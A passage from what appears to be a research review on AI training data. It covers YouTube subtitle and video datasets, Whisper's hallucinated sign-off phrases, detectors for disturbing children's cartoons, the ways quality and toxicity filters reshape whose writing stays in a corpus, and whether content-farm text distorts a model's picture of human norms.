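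The best-documented subtitle collection is YouTube Subtitles, part of the Pile. Proof News' *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI* reports that it holds 489 million words from 173,536 videos. Its creator found the videos with 495 search terms. The dozen that Proof News lists include "cake recipe", "quantum chromodynamics" and "flat earth", but no cartoon characters. The searches also brought in unexpected material, such as 146 videos from a talking parrot's channel, so the collection may still include children's videos.

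The subtitles average about 2,800 words per video, including translations. A two-minute cartoon with a repeated chorus would have far fewer, so it would count for less in training. More than 12,000 of the videos have since disappeared from YouTube, but their subtitles are still in the collection, because removing a video from YouTube doesn't change copies made earlier.

Apple, Nvidia and Salesforce have said they trained models on the Pile. Anthropic confirmed to Proof News that it had used the Pile for Claude, and said the dataset included "a very small subset of YouTube subtitles".

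YouTube-Commons is much larger. Oumi, which makes software for training models, describes it as nearly 45 billion words of transcripts and automatic translations from videos whose uploaders chose a licence that allows reuse. AI Alliance, an industry group, lists it as part of Common Corpus, a text collection for pretraining. But an open licence doesn't prove that the uploader made the video. Common Pile's *Creative Commons YouTube*, the documentation for another open dataset, reports "rampant license laundering", in which people put open licences on other people's work.

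The Common Pile team chose by hand more than 2,000 YouTube channels that regularly release original material with speech, then transcribed 1.1 million of their videos with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Choosing channels this way probably excludes nearly all video farms, along with most of the rest of YouTube.

Datasets of the videos themselves are even larger. Briefly's *At Least 15 Million YouTube Videos Have Been Snatched by AI Companies* quotes Alex Reisner of The Atlantic, who found 15.8 million videos from more than 2 million channels in at least 13 datasets. Nearly a million were how-to videos. The datasets usually omit names, but according to Tubefilter's *AI is trained on YouTube videos* (2025), Reisner extracted each video's identifier and looked it up on YouTube.

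Nieman Lab (2025) searched Reisner's database for news channels and found, for example, more than 88,000 videos from Fox News. It also traced some of the datasets to models. Microsoft researchers compiled HD-VILA-100M, which Meta used for its video generator Make-A-Video. Runway made its own list for its Gen-3 generator and tagged channels with notes such as "scrambling eggs" for the New York Times' cooking videos. A video's presence on such a list doesn't prove that a model trained on it, because companies may have left some videos out of training, as The Atlantic warns in a note reproduced in beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025).

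Developers have said little about training on YouTube videos. Only Meta, Amazon and Nvidia replied to Reisner, according to No Film School's *Big Tech Scraped Nearly 16 Million YouTube Videos to Train AI*, and they said they "respect" creators. Nieman Lab notes that Google has used some YouTube videos to train Gemini and the video generator Veo 3. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had also used YouTube videos, which OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied.

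Nobody seems to have published a count of children's, farmed or AI-made videos in any of these datasets. A count of children's videos looks feasible, because anyone with a list of children's channels could repeat Nieman Lab's search. YouTube-Commons records each video's title and channel, according to its catalogue entry at Princeton University. The advertising industry also has a standard category for children's videos, "Kid's Content", which alcohol brands and drug companies try to avoid. The test set in *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) includes 500 videos from it. Farmed videos would be harder to count, for the same reasons as farmed pages.

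### Phrases that Whisper adds to silence

Whisper's output shows a small, direct trace of YouTube. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper 301,317 recordings without speech, including animal noises, street sounds and silence. Whisper produced words for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of these outputs were "Thank you", and 12.9%, or roughly 15,700, were "Thanks for watching" or "thank you for watching". Rarer outputs included "hello everyone welcome to my channel" and a credit to Amara, a subtitling community.

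The team attributes these phrases to Whisper's training on video transcriptions. Perhaps many videos end with music over a caption that thanks the viewer, and Whisper learned to predict those words when nobody is talking. If so, boilerplate that appears often enough can become a model's default output when the input contains little information. The phrases aren't evidence of farmed content in particular, because hobbyists and lecturers thank their viewers too.

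In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) found that Whisper's large-v3 version still produced text for 44% of 800 clips of environmental sounds. They compared its internal activations on clips where it invented text with those on clips where it correctly produced none, and identified the four directions in which the activations differed most. Removing the components along those directions whenever Whisper assigned a probability of at least 5% to a clip having no speech cut the rate to 8%. The change also made Whisper reject 1.85% of real speech in a validation set of audiobook recordings.

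A simpler remedy is to run a separate speech detector first and send Whisper only the parts with speech. When Barański and colleagues tried this on speech with added noise, the better of two detectors cut the share of transcripts with invented or looping text from about 21% to 0.2%. Without this step, transcribing wordless cartoons with Whisper would add some invented "thanks for watching" lines to the corpus.

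### How builders filter video clips

Builders of video generators want short clips that move, look good and match their captions. Stability AI described a typical process in 2023 for its model Stable Video Diffusion. A program first splits each video wherever the scene changes, and other programs then test each clip:

- **Motion:** One program estimates how far things move between frames and drops clips that are nearly still.
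- **Appearance:** A model trained on people's ratings of images scores how attractive the frames look.
- **On-screen text:** Text recognition finds clips with a lot of writing on them.
- **Captions:** One model describes the clip, and another scores how well the description fits the frames.

Together these tests cut about 580 million clips to about 150 million. None of them screens for theme. The injection scene has moving characters, bright colours and no on-screen text. An accurate caption, such as "A cartoon man gives a woman an injection", would do well on the caption test whether the scene is kind or cruel. The appearance test might reject the crudest animation, but AI-made clips often look polished.

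Developers can add filters for nudity and gore, though a filter built for live-action footage may not work as well on cartoons. Automatic captions also describe visual events that a transcript leaves out, so a model trained on captioned clips could learn about an injection shown in a video from both the picture and the text.

### Detectors for disturbing cartoons

Researchers have built tools that classify videos by theme, mostly to protect children rather than to clean training data. For *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues, 2019), two of the researchers and 76 students labelled 4,797 videos as suitable for toddlers, disturbing, restricted to adults or irrelevant to toddlers. The classifier used titles, tags, thumbnails, view counts and similar data, but not the videos' frames or transcripts.

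It put 64.0% of videos in the correct one of the four groups. It scored 63.6% using only the thumbnail and 45.9% using only the title. Labeling every video irrelevant would have scored 40.4%, so titles alone helped little. This suggests that a text model could also learn little about a video's content from its title.

Accuracy rose to 84.3% when the team merged the four groups into appropriate and inappropriate. Labeling every video appropriate would have scored 71.9%. The classifier then flagged only about 1% of the 233,337 videos that the team had collected from Elsagate-related searches, channels and recommendations as inappropriate. That figure is hard to reconcile with the test results, because a classifier that wrongly flagged even 5% of appropriate videos would have flagged about 5% of the collection even if none of it was inappropriate. Either the appropriate videos in the test were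 unusually hard to classify, or the classifier misses many inappropriate ones and the true share is above 1%.

*Combating the Elsagate Phenomenon* (Ishikawa, Bollis and Avila, 2019) describes a detector that analyses the video itself, using one frame per second and the motion between frames. The dataset contained 1,396 Elsagate videos from channels that Reddit users had reported and 1,898 other cartoons from official channels such as Disney's. The detector scored 92.6% on videos collected seven months after its training set. However, a detector that scores well at first can fail on videos only a few months newer. Another network scored 96.1% on the earlier videos but 62.0% on the later ones, where guessing would score 50%.

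Each video took its label from its channel, so a harmless counting song from a reported channel counted as Elsagate. Most of the errors were nursery or counting rhymes. A network could also score well by telling cheap animation from expensive animation. That would be a flaw in a detector of disturbing scenes. It might help find farmed video, but it could also reject a student's homemade cartoon.

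Newer detectors combine video and text. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) tested several on potentially harmful teen videos from the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai. A classifier that used only text was right 78.6% of the time, one that used only video 72.3%, and one that combined them 92.6%. A fine-tuned vision-language model reached 94.3%. Combining video and text could also help detect Elsagate videos, where a cheerful song accompanies an unpleasant scene.

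Naming the exact risk in a video is harder for models. For *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing*, Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts label 605 AI-made videos with 26 kinds of risk to young children, such as distorted bodies and dangerous behaviour. The team scored models by F1, which is 1 if a model finds every risk and raises no false alarms. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 0.50 on the 26 labels and 0.75 when the team merged them into six categories. The team's own system missed a cue that appeared too briefly to show up in the 64 frames it sampled, and it mistook a cartoon pig's stiff walk for a sign of abnormal behaviour.

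### Cleaning a training set with a detector

A detector that makes too many mistakes for a video platform may still be good enough to filter a training dataset. Suppose a dataset contains a million cartoons, 1% of them disturbing, and a detector correctly classifies 92.6% of the disturbing cartoons and 92.6% of the others. Filtering would remove 9,260 of the 10,000 disturbing cartoons, along with 73,260 of the 990,000 others. The disturbing share would fall from 1% to about 0.08%.

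Only 11% of the removed cartoons would be disturbing. A platform that deleted videos on that basis would be unfair to thousands of creators, but a dataset builder might accept losing the harmless ones, since Stability AI's process discarded about three quarters of its clips. The scan could also take fairly little compute. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* still reports 93.4% accuracy using only the first ten seconds of each video, though a scan that short could miss an Elsagate video that opens innocently.

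A detector that looks only for disturbing scenes would leave most farmed children's video in place. For example, it would miss a channel that posts fifty harmless AI-made alphabet songs a day. Checking whole channels may work better, because it reveals upload rates and repeated titles.

In *YouTubers Not madeForKids*, Gkolemi, Markatos and colleagues (2022) returned to the labelled videos from *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* and found that almost 60% of the disturbing ones were still online in mid-2021, so dataset builders could still have downloaded them. Their classifier rated each channel's risk from features such as keywords, country and subscriber counts, without analysing any video. Given one channel that had posted a disturbing video and one that hadn't, it rated the first as riskier about 87% of the time.

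YouTube's own "made for kids" label would be a poor filter for disturbing videos. Only 3% of the channels with disturbing videos carried it, compared with 25% of the suitable channels, so a dataset builder who excluded labelled channels would remove mostly the better children's videos.

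## How filtering changes whose norms remain in the corpus

A filter that removes farmed pages also removes pages by genuine authors, and it removes far more from some kinds of author than others. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 pages about phones at the dinner table: 200 farmed articles, 400 personal posts by people who mention checking their phones, and 400 etiquette columns that tell them not to. A filter keeps 25% of the farmed articles, 30% of the posts (which are short and chatty) and 90% of the columns. The farmed share falls from 20% to about 9%, but the corpus now has three columns for every post instead of one. A model trained on it would therefore get much more evidence of what people disapprove of than of what they do. The filter would have caused that shift even if the crawl had contained no farmed articles.

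### Blocklists, dialects and school newspapers

C4, Google's 2019 corpus, dropped every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without this filter and found that the filter had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. They grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by subject, and only 31% fell into groups that were mostly sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

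Filtering was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample, 22% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. A page that argues for or against same-sex marriage is direct evidence of what people approve of, so removing it affects the injunctive norms a model can learn.

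The list also removed 42% of the pages that a dialect classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. These rates are uncertain because the classifier mislabels many pages. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), native speakers checked C4 pages that the same classifier had labelled African American English. Among pages labelled with at least 90% confidence, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so some of the supposed dialect that the blocklist removed was probably keyword spam.

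Deas and colleagues also report that 13 of 16 newer filters were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English. They used the same classifier to choose the test pages, so this result has the same weakness.

A more recent audit avoids the dialect problem by looking at who a sentence mentions. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters for toxic or sexual language on Common Crawl sentences. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read. The share may be lower for flagged text in general, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

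Quality classifiers select authors less directly. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-3 and scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was small; doubling local home values, for example, added about one percentage point to a school's average score. All the factors together explained about 14% of the variation between schools.

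Subject and style affected the score more. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food, and using words such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The classifier scored reliable and unreliable news sites about the same. An invented political story could therefore score higher than a student's account of family dinners.

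Even a filter that only checks a page's language can favor authors from some regions over others. *AboutMe* (2024) found that common language classifiers miss English pages from regions where English is not the main language, especially Asia, even when the pages match others in length and topic.

### What educational-value classifiers favour

Today's educational-value classifiers remove a lot of spam, but they remove some kinds of personal writing even more thoroughly. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, started with 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had already passed format rules and deduplication. They sorted the pages by topic and format, then checked how the mix changed when they kept only about the top 15% of text, as scored by the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifier.

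| Kind of page | Before | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and adverts | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| List articles ("Top 10" and similar) | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

FineWeb-Edu cut the share of spam by about three quarters and the share of user reviews by about nine tenths. Pages about social life fell from 4.8% to 1.3%. DCLM, whose examples of good text include Reddit explanations, kept more spam but raised the share of blogs and comments.

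Neither classifier changed the share of list articles much, and both raised the share of tutorials, a format that content farms use heavily. "Spam" here means pages such as keyword lists and short adverts, so a well-organized farmed article on unblocking a sink would count as a tutorial. The table can't show how many of the tutorials are farmed, or how many of the "personal" blogs have invented authors.

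A farm can also adapt to these classifiers more easily than a diarist can. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5, and roughly 6% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. A farm that already writes with a language model could request the same style by adding one line to its prompt.

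*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) offers a partial explanation for why ordinary writing does badly in filtering. Classifiers trained to recognise a small trusted collection favour the text least like general web text, even within that collection.

The effect on a finished model is less clear. Wettig and colleagues trained small models on each selection and tested them on Social IQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations. The model trained on unfiltered text scored 49.9%, the FineWeb-Edu model 47.9% and the DCLM model 50.7%. FineWeb-Edu loses most pages about social life, so a lower score is expected, but a two-point difference between two small models could easily be chance.

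The choice of test also affects which authors remain. Wettig and colleagues calculated the mix of topics that would most improve scores on each of two common tests. The mix for MMLU, an exam-style test, cut pages about social life to 0.1%, while the mix for HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday scenes continue, raised them to 6.1%.

Builders can limit the shift. *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes a small open model, reports that training on FineWeb-Edu gave better results on school-type tests, training on DCLM gave better results on commonsense ones, and a 60/40 mix kept most of both advantages. In *CuraWeb*, quality filtering and deduplication left the balance of topics almost unchanged, and a final step then deliberately added more health, science and education. The balance of authors could still change, though, since a filter could replace patients' stories with medical reference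 pages without changing the share of health content.

### Models trained with and without filters

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of filtering by training 28 models that differed only in their data. In one set of experiments, they removed pages that scored badly on a quality classifier. In another, they removed pages that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, rated as likely to be insulting, obscene or threatening.

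Removing the lowest-quality 9% of C4 raised scores on question-answering tests by 2.5% on average. Quality filtering also made models about 2% better at recognising toxic text, but they produced more toxic text and did worse on questions about books.

Toxicity filtering had nearly the opposite effects. The models produced less toxic text but became worse at recognising it. The strictest filter, which removed 39% of the data, also lowered question-answering scores by 2.7%, though some of that loss may be due to having less data. The models that recognised toxic text best were trained on data from a reversed filter, which removed the *least* toxic pages.

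All the models had the same extra training on labelled examples before the recognition tests, but the gap remained. If farmed text works the same way, a model that saw little of it in pretraining might be worse at spotting a content farm, for example when searching the web for a user.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text to pretraining. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data, in five-point steps. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. One was steering, which involves finding the direction in a model's internal activations that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushing the activations toward the harmless side as the model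 writes.

The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups. Lower is better.

| Correction | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on worked examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

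The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it before correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. The benefit peaked when 4chan posts were about 10% to 15% of the data, depending on the method. Strong steering badly damaged the 4chan model, raising its perplexity on ordinary web text from about 14 to 25. Weak steering raised it by less than one point, so the weak steering result is more useful.

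Li and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts must share dimensions. If each concept *i* has a direction *v*ᵢ of length 1, its entanglement is the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*. Entanglement is 0 for two directions at right angles and 0.5 for two directions at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would also move it half a unit along some unrelated concept's direction.

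In a toy model with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled with the others as the team added examples of it. Results from the larger models indirectly supported this finding. A simple classifier detected toxicity from the activations more accurately in a model trained with 25% 4chan posts than in one trained on C4 alone.

### Whether the result would carry over to farmed text

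The result might also hold for crude content farms. Pages of strung-together keywords are easy to tell from ordinary prose, so a model could plausibly learn a separate direction for them, and a developer could then steer the model away from it. Li and colleagues tested only toxicity and left other features to future work.

Tidy farmed articles are a harder case. An insult is visible in the text, but the purpose of an article on cheating partners may not be, and a model can't learn a clean direction for a difference it can't detect. Steering also needs labelled examples. ToxiGen supplied almost 9,000 for toxicity, but someone would have to build a comparable set for farmed text, perhaps from the pages of known farms.

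Correcting an inflated estimate of how many partners cheat also differs from reducing toxicity, because the estimate is a belief and toxicity is mostly a way of writing. Steering a model away from a content farm's style could make its answers sound more careful without changing the estimate.

Li and colleagues added 4chan posts because C4 contained very little toxic text. But web corpora already contain farmed text, and a single farm supplied about an eighth of the words in Slovak FineWeb2. The experiment therefore supports keeping some farmed text but is a poor reason to add more.

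### Removing more or correcting later

The case for removing more before training is that later correction may not last. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which post-training bypassed the mechanism behind toxic output without erasing it, and in which ordinary fine-tuning later undid the correction by accident. Correction also requires a developer to know what is wrong, whereas deleting a farm's ten thousand articles on infidelity keeps them from distorting the model's estimate even if the developer never knows they would have. Longpre and colleagues also found that quality filtering can improve a model even though it shrinks the training set. Removal is also common practice. For example, the *Apertus* (2025) team filters toxic web pages before training its open multilingual model, though it exempts FineWeb-Edu as selective enough already.

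The argument for keeping more text is that deletion can't be corrected later. Post-training can teach a model to be polite, but it is unlikely to replace millions of missing reviews, arguments and personal stories. *FineVision* (2025) cites a study in which keeping only English image captions raised scores on Western-centred tests but worsened the model's understanding of other cultures. The experiments by Longpre and by Li also suggest that a model needs some bad examples to recognise bad text and avoid producing it. Most of this evidence concerns toxicity and comes from models far smaller than today's commercial ones.

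The better choice probably depends on the farm. Deleting the Slovak farm by its web addresses would remove mostly junk and affect few genuine authors. Raising a quality threshold until tidy farmed articles disappear would affect far more of them, because the filter would remove reviews and diaries first.

Developers could also keep doubtful pages and label them. Li and colleagues tested an existing method that adds a note to each training document saying whether it is toxic, then asks the finished model for non-toxic text. With no 4chan posts in the training data, the method cut the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0, but on a second set of prompts the score fell only from 31.2 to 30.1. A similar note could mark pages from suspected content farms. Labeling would need the same detectors as deletion, but a genuine author's page would stay in the corpus even if it were mislabeled.

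## How a model could mistake farmed text for what people want

Farmed text that gets past the filters doesn't necessarily distort a model's picture of people. A person can read gossip magazines for years without concluding that most marriages end in scandal, and a model might similarly learn that content farms exaggerate. The argument that farmed text does distort the picture has four premises:

1. Farmed content reflects what ranking systems reward.
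2. Ranking systems reward attention, which departs from the preferences people endorse.
3. Pretraining fits a model to the frequencies in its text.
4. The model treats those frequencies as facts about people, not as features of one genre of writing.

If all four premises are true, a model will tend to overestimate how common, accepted or wanted something is when it draws clicks. The last premise is the most doubtful, because language models are very good at distinguishing kinds of text.

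### What ranking rewards

Farmed content reflects ranking almost by definition, because producers check their view counts and copy whatever did well. But they also publish failures, and a crawler may collect a page that nobody visited. Much farmed content therefore shows what producers expected to do well, and their expectations improve as they copy real hits.

It is less clear how far ranking changes what everyone else writes. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,000 American users of the social network Bluesky each used one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Compared with a feed that showed the newest posts first, a feed ranked by predicted engagement did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. But the experiment did not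 change how many people saw each user's own posts, and farms respond to the size of their audience. The result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that ranking changes what farms publish, though it may change ordinary posts less.

### Attention and endorsed preference

Kleinberg and colleagues put the gap between attention and preference into two formulas. In their model, a user views items one at a time. Each item is worth *v* on average to the user's reflective side and costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective side wants to continue with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side keeps the user there for another item with probability *p*, which the paper calls the content's moreishness. The expected number of items viewed, *T*, and the expected net benefit, *S*, are:

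*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the items the reflective side wanted, and the second covers the items after those. For example, if *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, the reflective side wants five items on average and gains 1 from each.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
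| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0, because the user stops visiting | 0 |

If a platform lengthened sessions by raising moreishness alone, sessions would be longest exactly when users gained nothing from visiting. The gap between engagement and benefit is smaller if moreish content is also more valuable, and the two can then rise together for a while before they diverge.

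*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a real ranking has this problem by studying 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The team also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

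The engagement ranking selected tweets that were angrier than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Overall, people wanted the tweets it selected very slightly more than the newest ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted the political tweets it selected less (by 0.18). Earlier tests at Twitter had found that the ranking increased the time people spent there. What held people's attention therefore differed from what they said they wanted, but mainly in politics and not by much. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

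The preferences people endorse aren't necessarily kinder, either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked roughly 20 tweets for each person by what that person said they wanted, anger and hostility both fell, but hostility fell almost entirely because fewer tweets attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

The gap looked larger for news in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults. The feeds participants arranged for themselves resembled the engagement-maximising feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did. All the feeds drew on the same limited pool of stories, so the result is better evidence of how people want stories ordered than of what they would choose from the whole web.

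These studies concern posts and news, not content farms, but farms that depend on recommendations face the same kind of ranking. The premise is weaker for search, because someone who searches for how to unblock a sink and clicks on a farmed article probably does want to unblock one.

### Frequencies in text

Pretraining reduces a model's prediction error, which is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Suppose that in some context the text continues with "cheating" 30% of the time and "faithful" 70%. A model that gives "cheating" probability *p* and "faithful" probability 1 − *p* has an average error of −0.3 log *p* − 0.7 log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.3. That minimum depends only on the frequencies in the text, whatever share of partners actually cheat.

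The two would differ even without any farms, because people tend to write about the unusual and leave out the obvious. This is called reporting bias, and Gordon and Van Durme described the problem it poses for text-based learning in 2013. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives two standard examples: writers seldom mention that grass is green, and news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces the bias to a rule of conversation that speakers should not say more than the listener needs.

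In *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), models were worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones than at recognising impossible ones. The paper suggests that reporting bias explains this, since people write a lot about unlikely events but hardly ever about impossible ones. Much of what people do wrong in relationships, at work or at the dinner table is unlikely but possible, so it is the kind of event the models had trouble judging.

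Larger models can overcome some of this. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked models such as PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models can avoid errors that come from counting which words appear together. Colours may be an easy case, though, because a banana's colour is public knowledge and nobody has a reason to hide it. How often people search a partner's phone is much harder to work out from indirect mentions.

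Farmed text could reduce reporting bias or make it worse. Ten thousand articles on cheating partners would add to the excess of drama in the corpus, but an article on how to boil an egg describes something most writers would never bother to explain. Farms publish such articles because people search for them. A corpus with some farmed text might therefore give a fuller picture of everyday chores than one without it.

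Engagement affects these frequencies mainly by changing how much text gets published, since pages seldom include their view counts. A popular article gains influence only when other producers publish variations of it, or when people quote and discuss it. A model therefore usually learns what producers made a lot of rather than what readers clicked on most. One exception is WebText, for which OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose pages.

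In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested how closely models' answers follow the balance of views in their training data. They sampled documents from the training data of three model families and had a language model label each document's stance on eight policies, such as a larger welfare state. The corpus's score on a policy is (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), where *S* is the number of documents that support it and *O* the number that oppose it, so 30 in favour and 10 against would give 0.5. They then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites.

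The models' scores correlated with those of their training data at 0.88 on average. This fits the premise but is weaker evidence than it looks, because each correlation rests on only eight policies and the pretraining corpora also correlated with one another at 0.96 on average. A model's answers would therefore match almost any of these corpora, even one it hadn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues also point out that a correlation can't show whether changing the data would change the model.

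### Telling a genre from a fact

A model can match the frequencies in its corpus without treating every claim in it as true, because it learns frequencies separately for each context. In an invented example, one farm supplies 12.3% of a corpus's words, the share a single farm had in Slovak FineWeb2. When the farm's pages discuss whether most people secretly check their partner's phone, they say yes 90% of the time, while other text says yes 20% of the time. The question comes up equally often in both.

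A model that ignored the source would combine the two rates:

0.123 × 90% + 0.877 × 20% = 28.6%

The farm would have raised the model's figure by more than two fifths. But a model can also use the style of a prompt to estimate what kind of text it is continuing. If that style is *R* times as likely in ordinary text as in the farm's text, the probability that the prompt comes from the farm is 0.123/(0.123 + 0.877*R*). With *R* = 50, this is about 0.3%, so the farm has almost no influence and the model outputs yes about 20.2% of the time.

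| Style of the prompt | Chance that it is farmed | Model says yes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times likelier in farmed text | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Equally likely in both | 12.3% | 28.6% |
| Twice as likely in ordinary text | 6.6% | 24.6% |
| 50 times likelier in ordinary text | 0.3% | 20.2% |

The same model would output "yes" 81% of the time in one context and 20% in another, and both would be good predictions of the text. Pretraining favors this separation because a model that used 28.6% everywhere would make larger errors on both kinds of page.

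Fluent farmed text would weaken the separation. If half of the farm's text matched ordinary prose in style, even a prompt in an ordinary style would give about 24.7%. A prompt with few cues would also weaken it, since a bare question such as "Do most people check their partner's phone?" might come from a farmed headline, a forum or a psychology student.

The risk is higher still on narrow topics. If the farm supplied 80% of everything written on the question, a model would answer yes 76% of the time with no cues and about 25% of the time with a clearly ordinary prompt. Even if the model separated farmed text from ordinary text perfectly, it would still answer yes 20% of the time, the rate in ordinary text. Because of reporting bias, the true share of people who check could be quite different from that rate.

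### How well models separate junk

The best evidence that models can separate junk from useful text comes from Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto's *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). They trained models of different sizes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, then measured how well each model predicted cleaner text. With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. Adding documents with shuffled words hurt small models but eventually helped larger ones.

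Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle bad data with components that don't interfere with those it uses for good data, while a small model has to use the same components for both. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model. If each kind of data has clearly separate inputs and the model has enough capacity, it can fit every kind as well as if it had trained on that kind alone.

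Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the whole of Common Crawl, skipping the filters would help only at around 10³⁰ computing operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They also identify two cases where separation should fail, and both match the example above. One is false text that looks like good text, such as many fluent pages stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen. The other is the very start of a document, where the model has no earlier words to use. A model trained with shuffled documents lost its advantage when predicting the first token.

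They argue that neither case matters much in practice. Most uses of a model involve more than a few tokens, and a small search of Common Crawl found far more pages supporting the right answers to exam questions than contradicting them. College biology questions averaged 2.67 supporting documents and 0.17 refuting ones. That is reassuring about biology, but claims about private behaviour may lack such a majority, because few people publish a page saying they have never checked their partner's phone.

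Labelling the source of each document can help a model separate farmed text from the rest. In an experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, and adding a special marker to the start of every useful document greatly increased how much knowledge the model stored. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that scrambled web addresses helped as much as real ones, so a marker doesn't need to mean anything as long as it lets the model tell which documents belong together.

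Training with labels can also make a model worse at completing short, unlabelled prompts. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on strings from artificial grammars, sometimes with labels that gave the rules behind each string. Given the first five symbols and no label, a model trained without labels completed 81% of strings correctly, while one trained with full labels completed none. With 25 symbols, the two did about equally well. The model trained with labels had apparently relied on them and needed more text to work out the rules without them.

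*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found a similar pattern on real web text, where training with web addresses improved test results only when the prompt included five worked examples. A developer who labelled suspected farms might therefore get a model that distinguishes them from other sources well in long documents but poorly when a user asks a one-line question.

### Whether models discount unreliable sources

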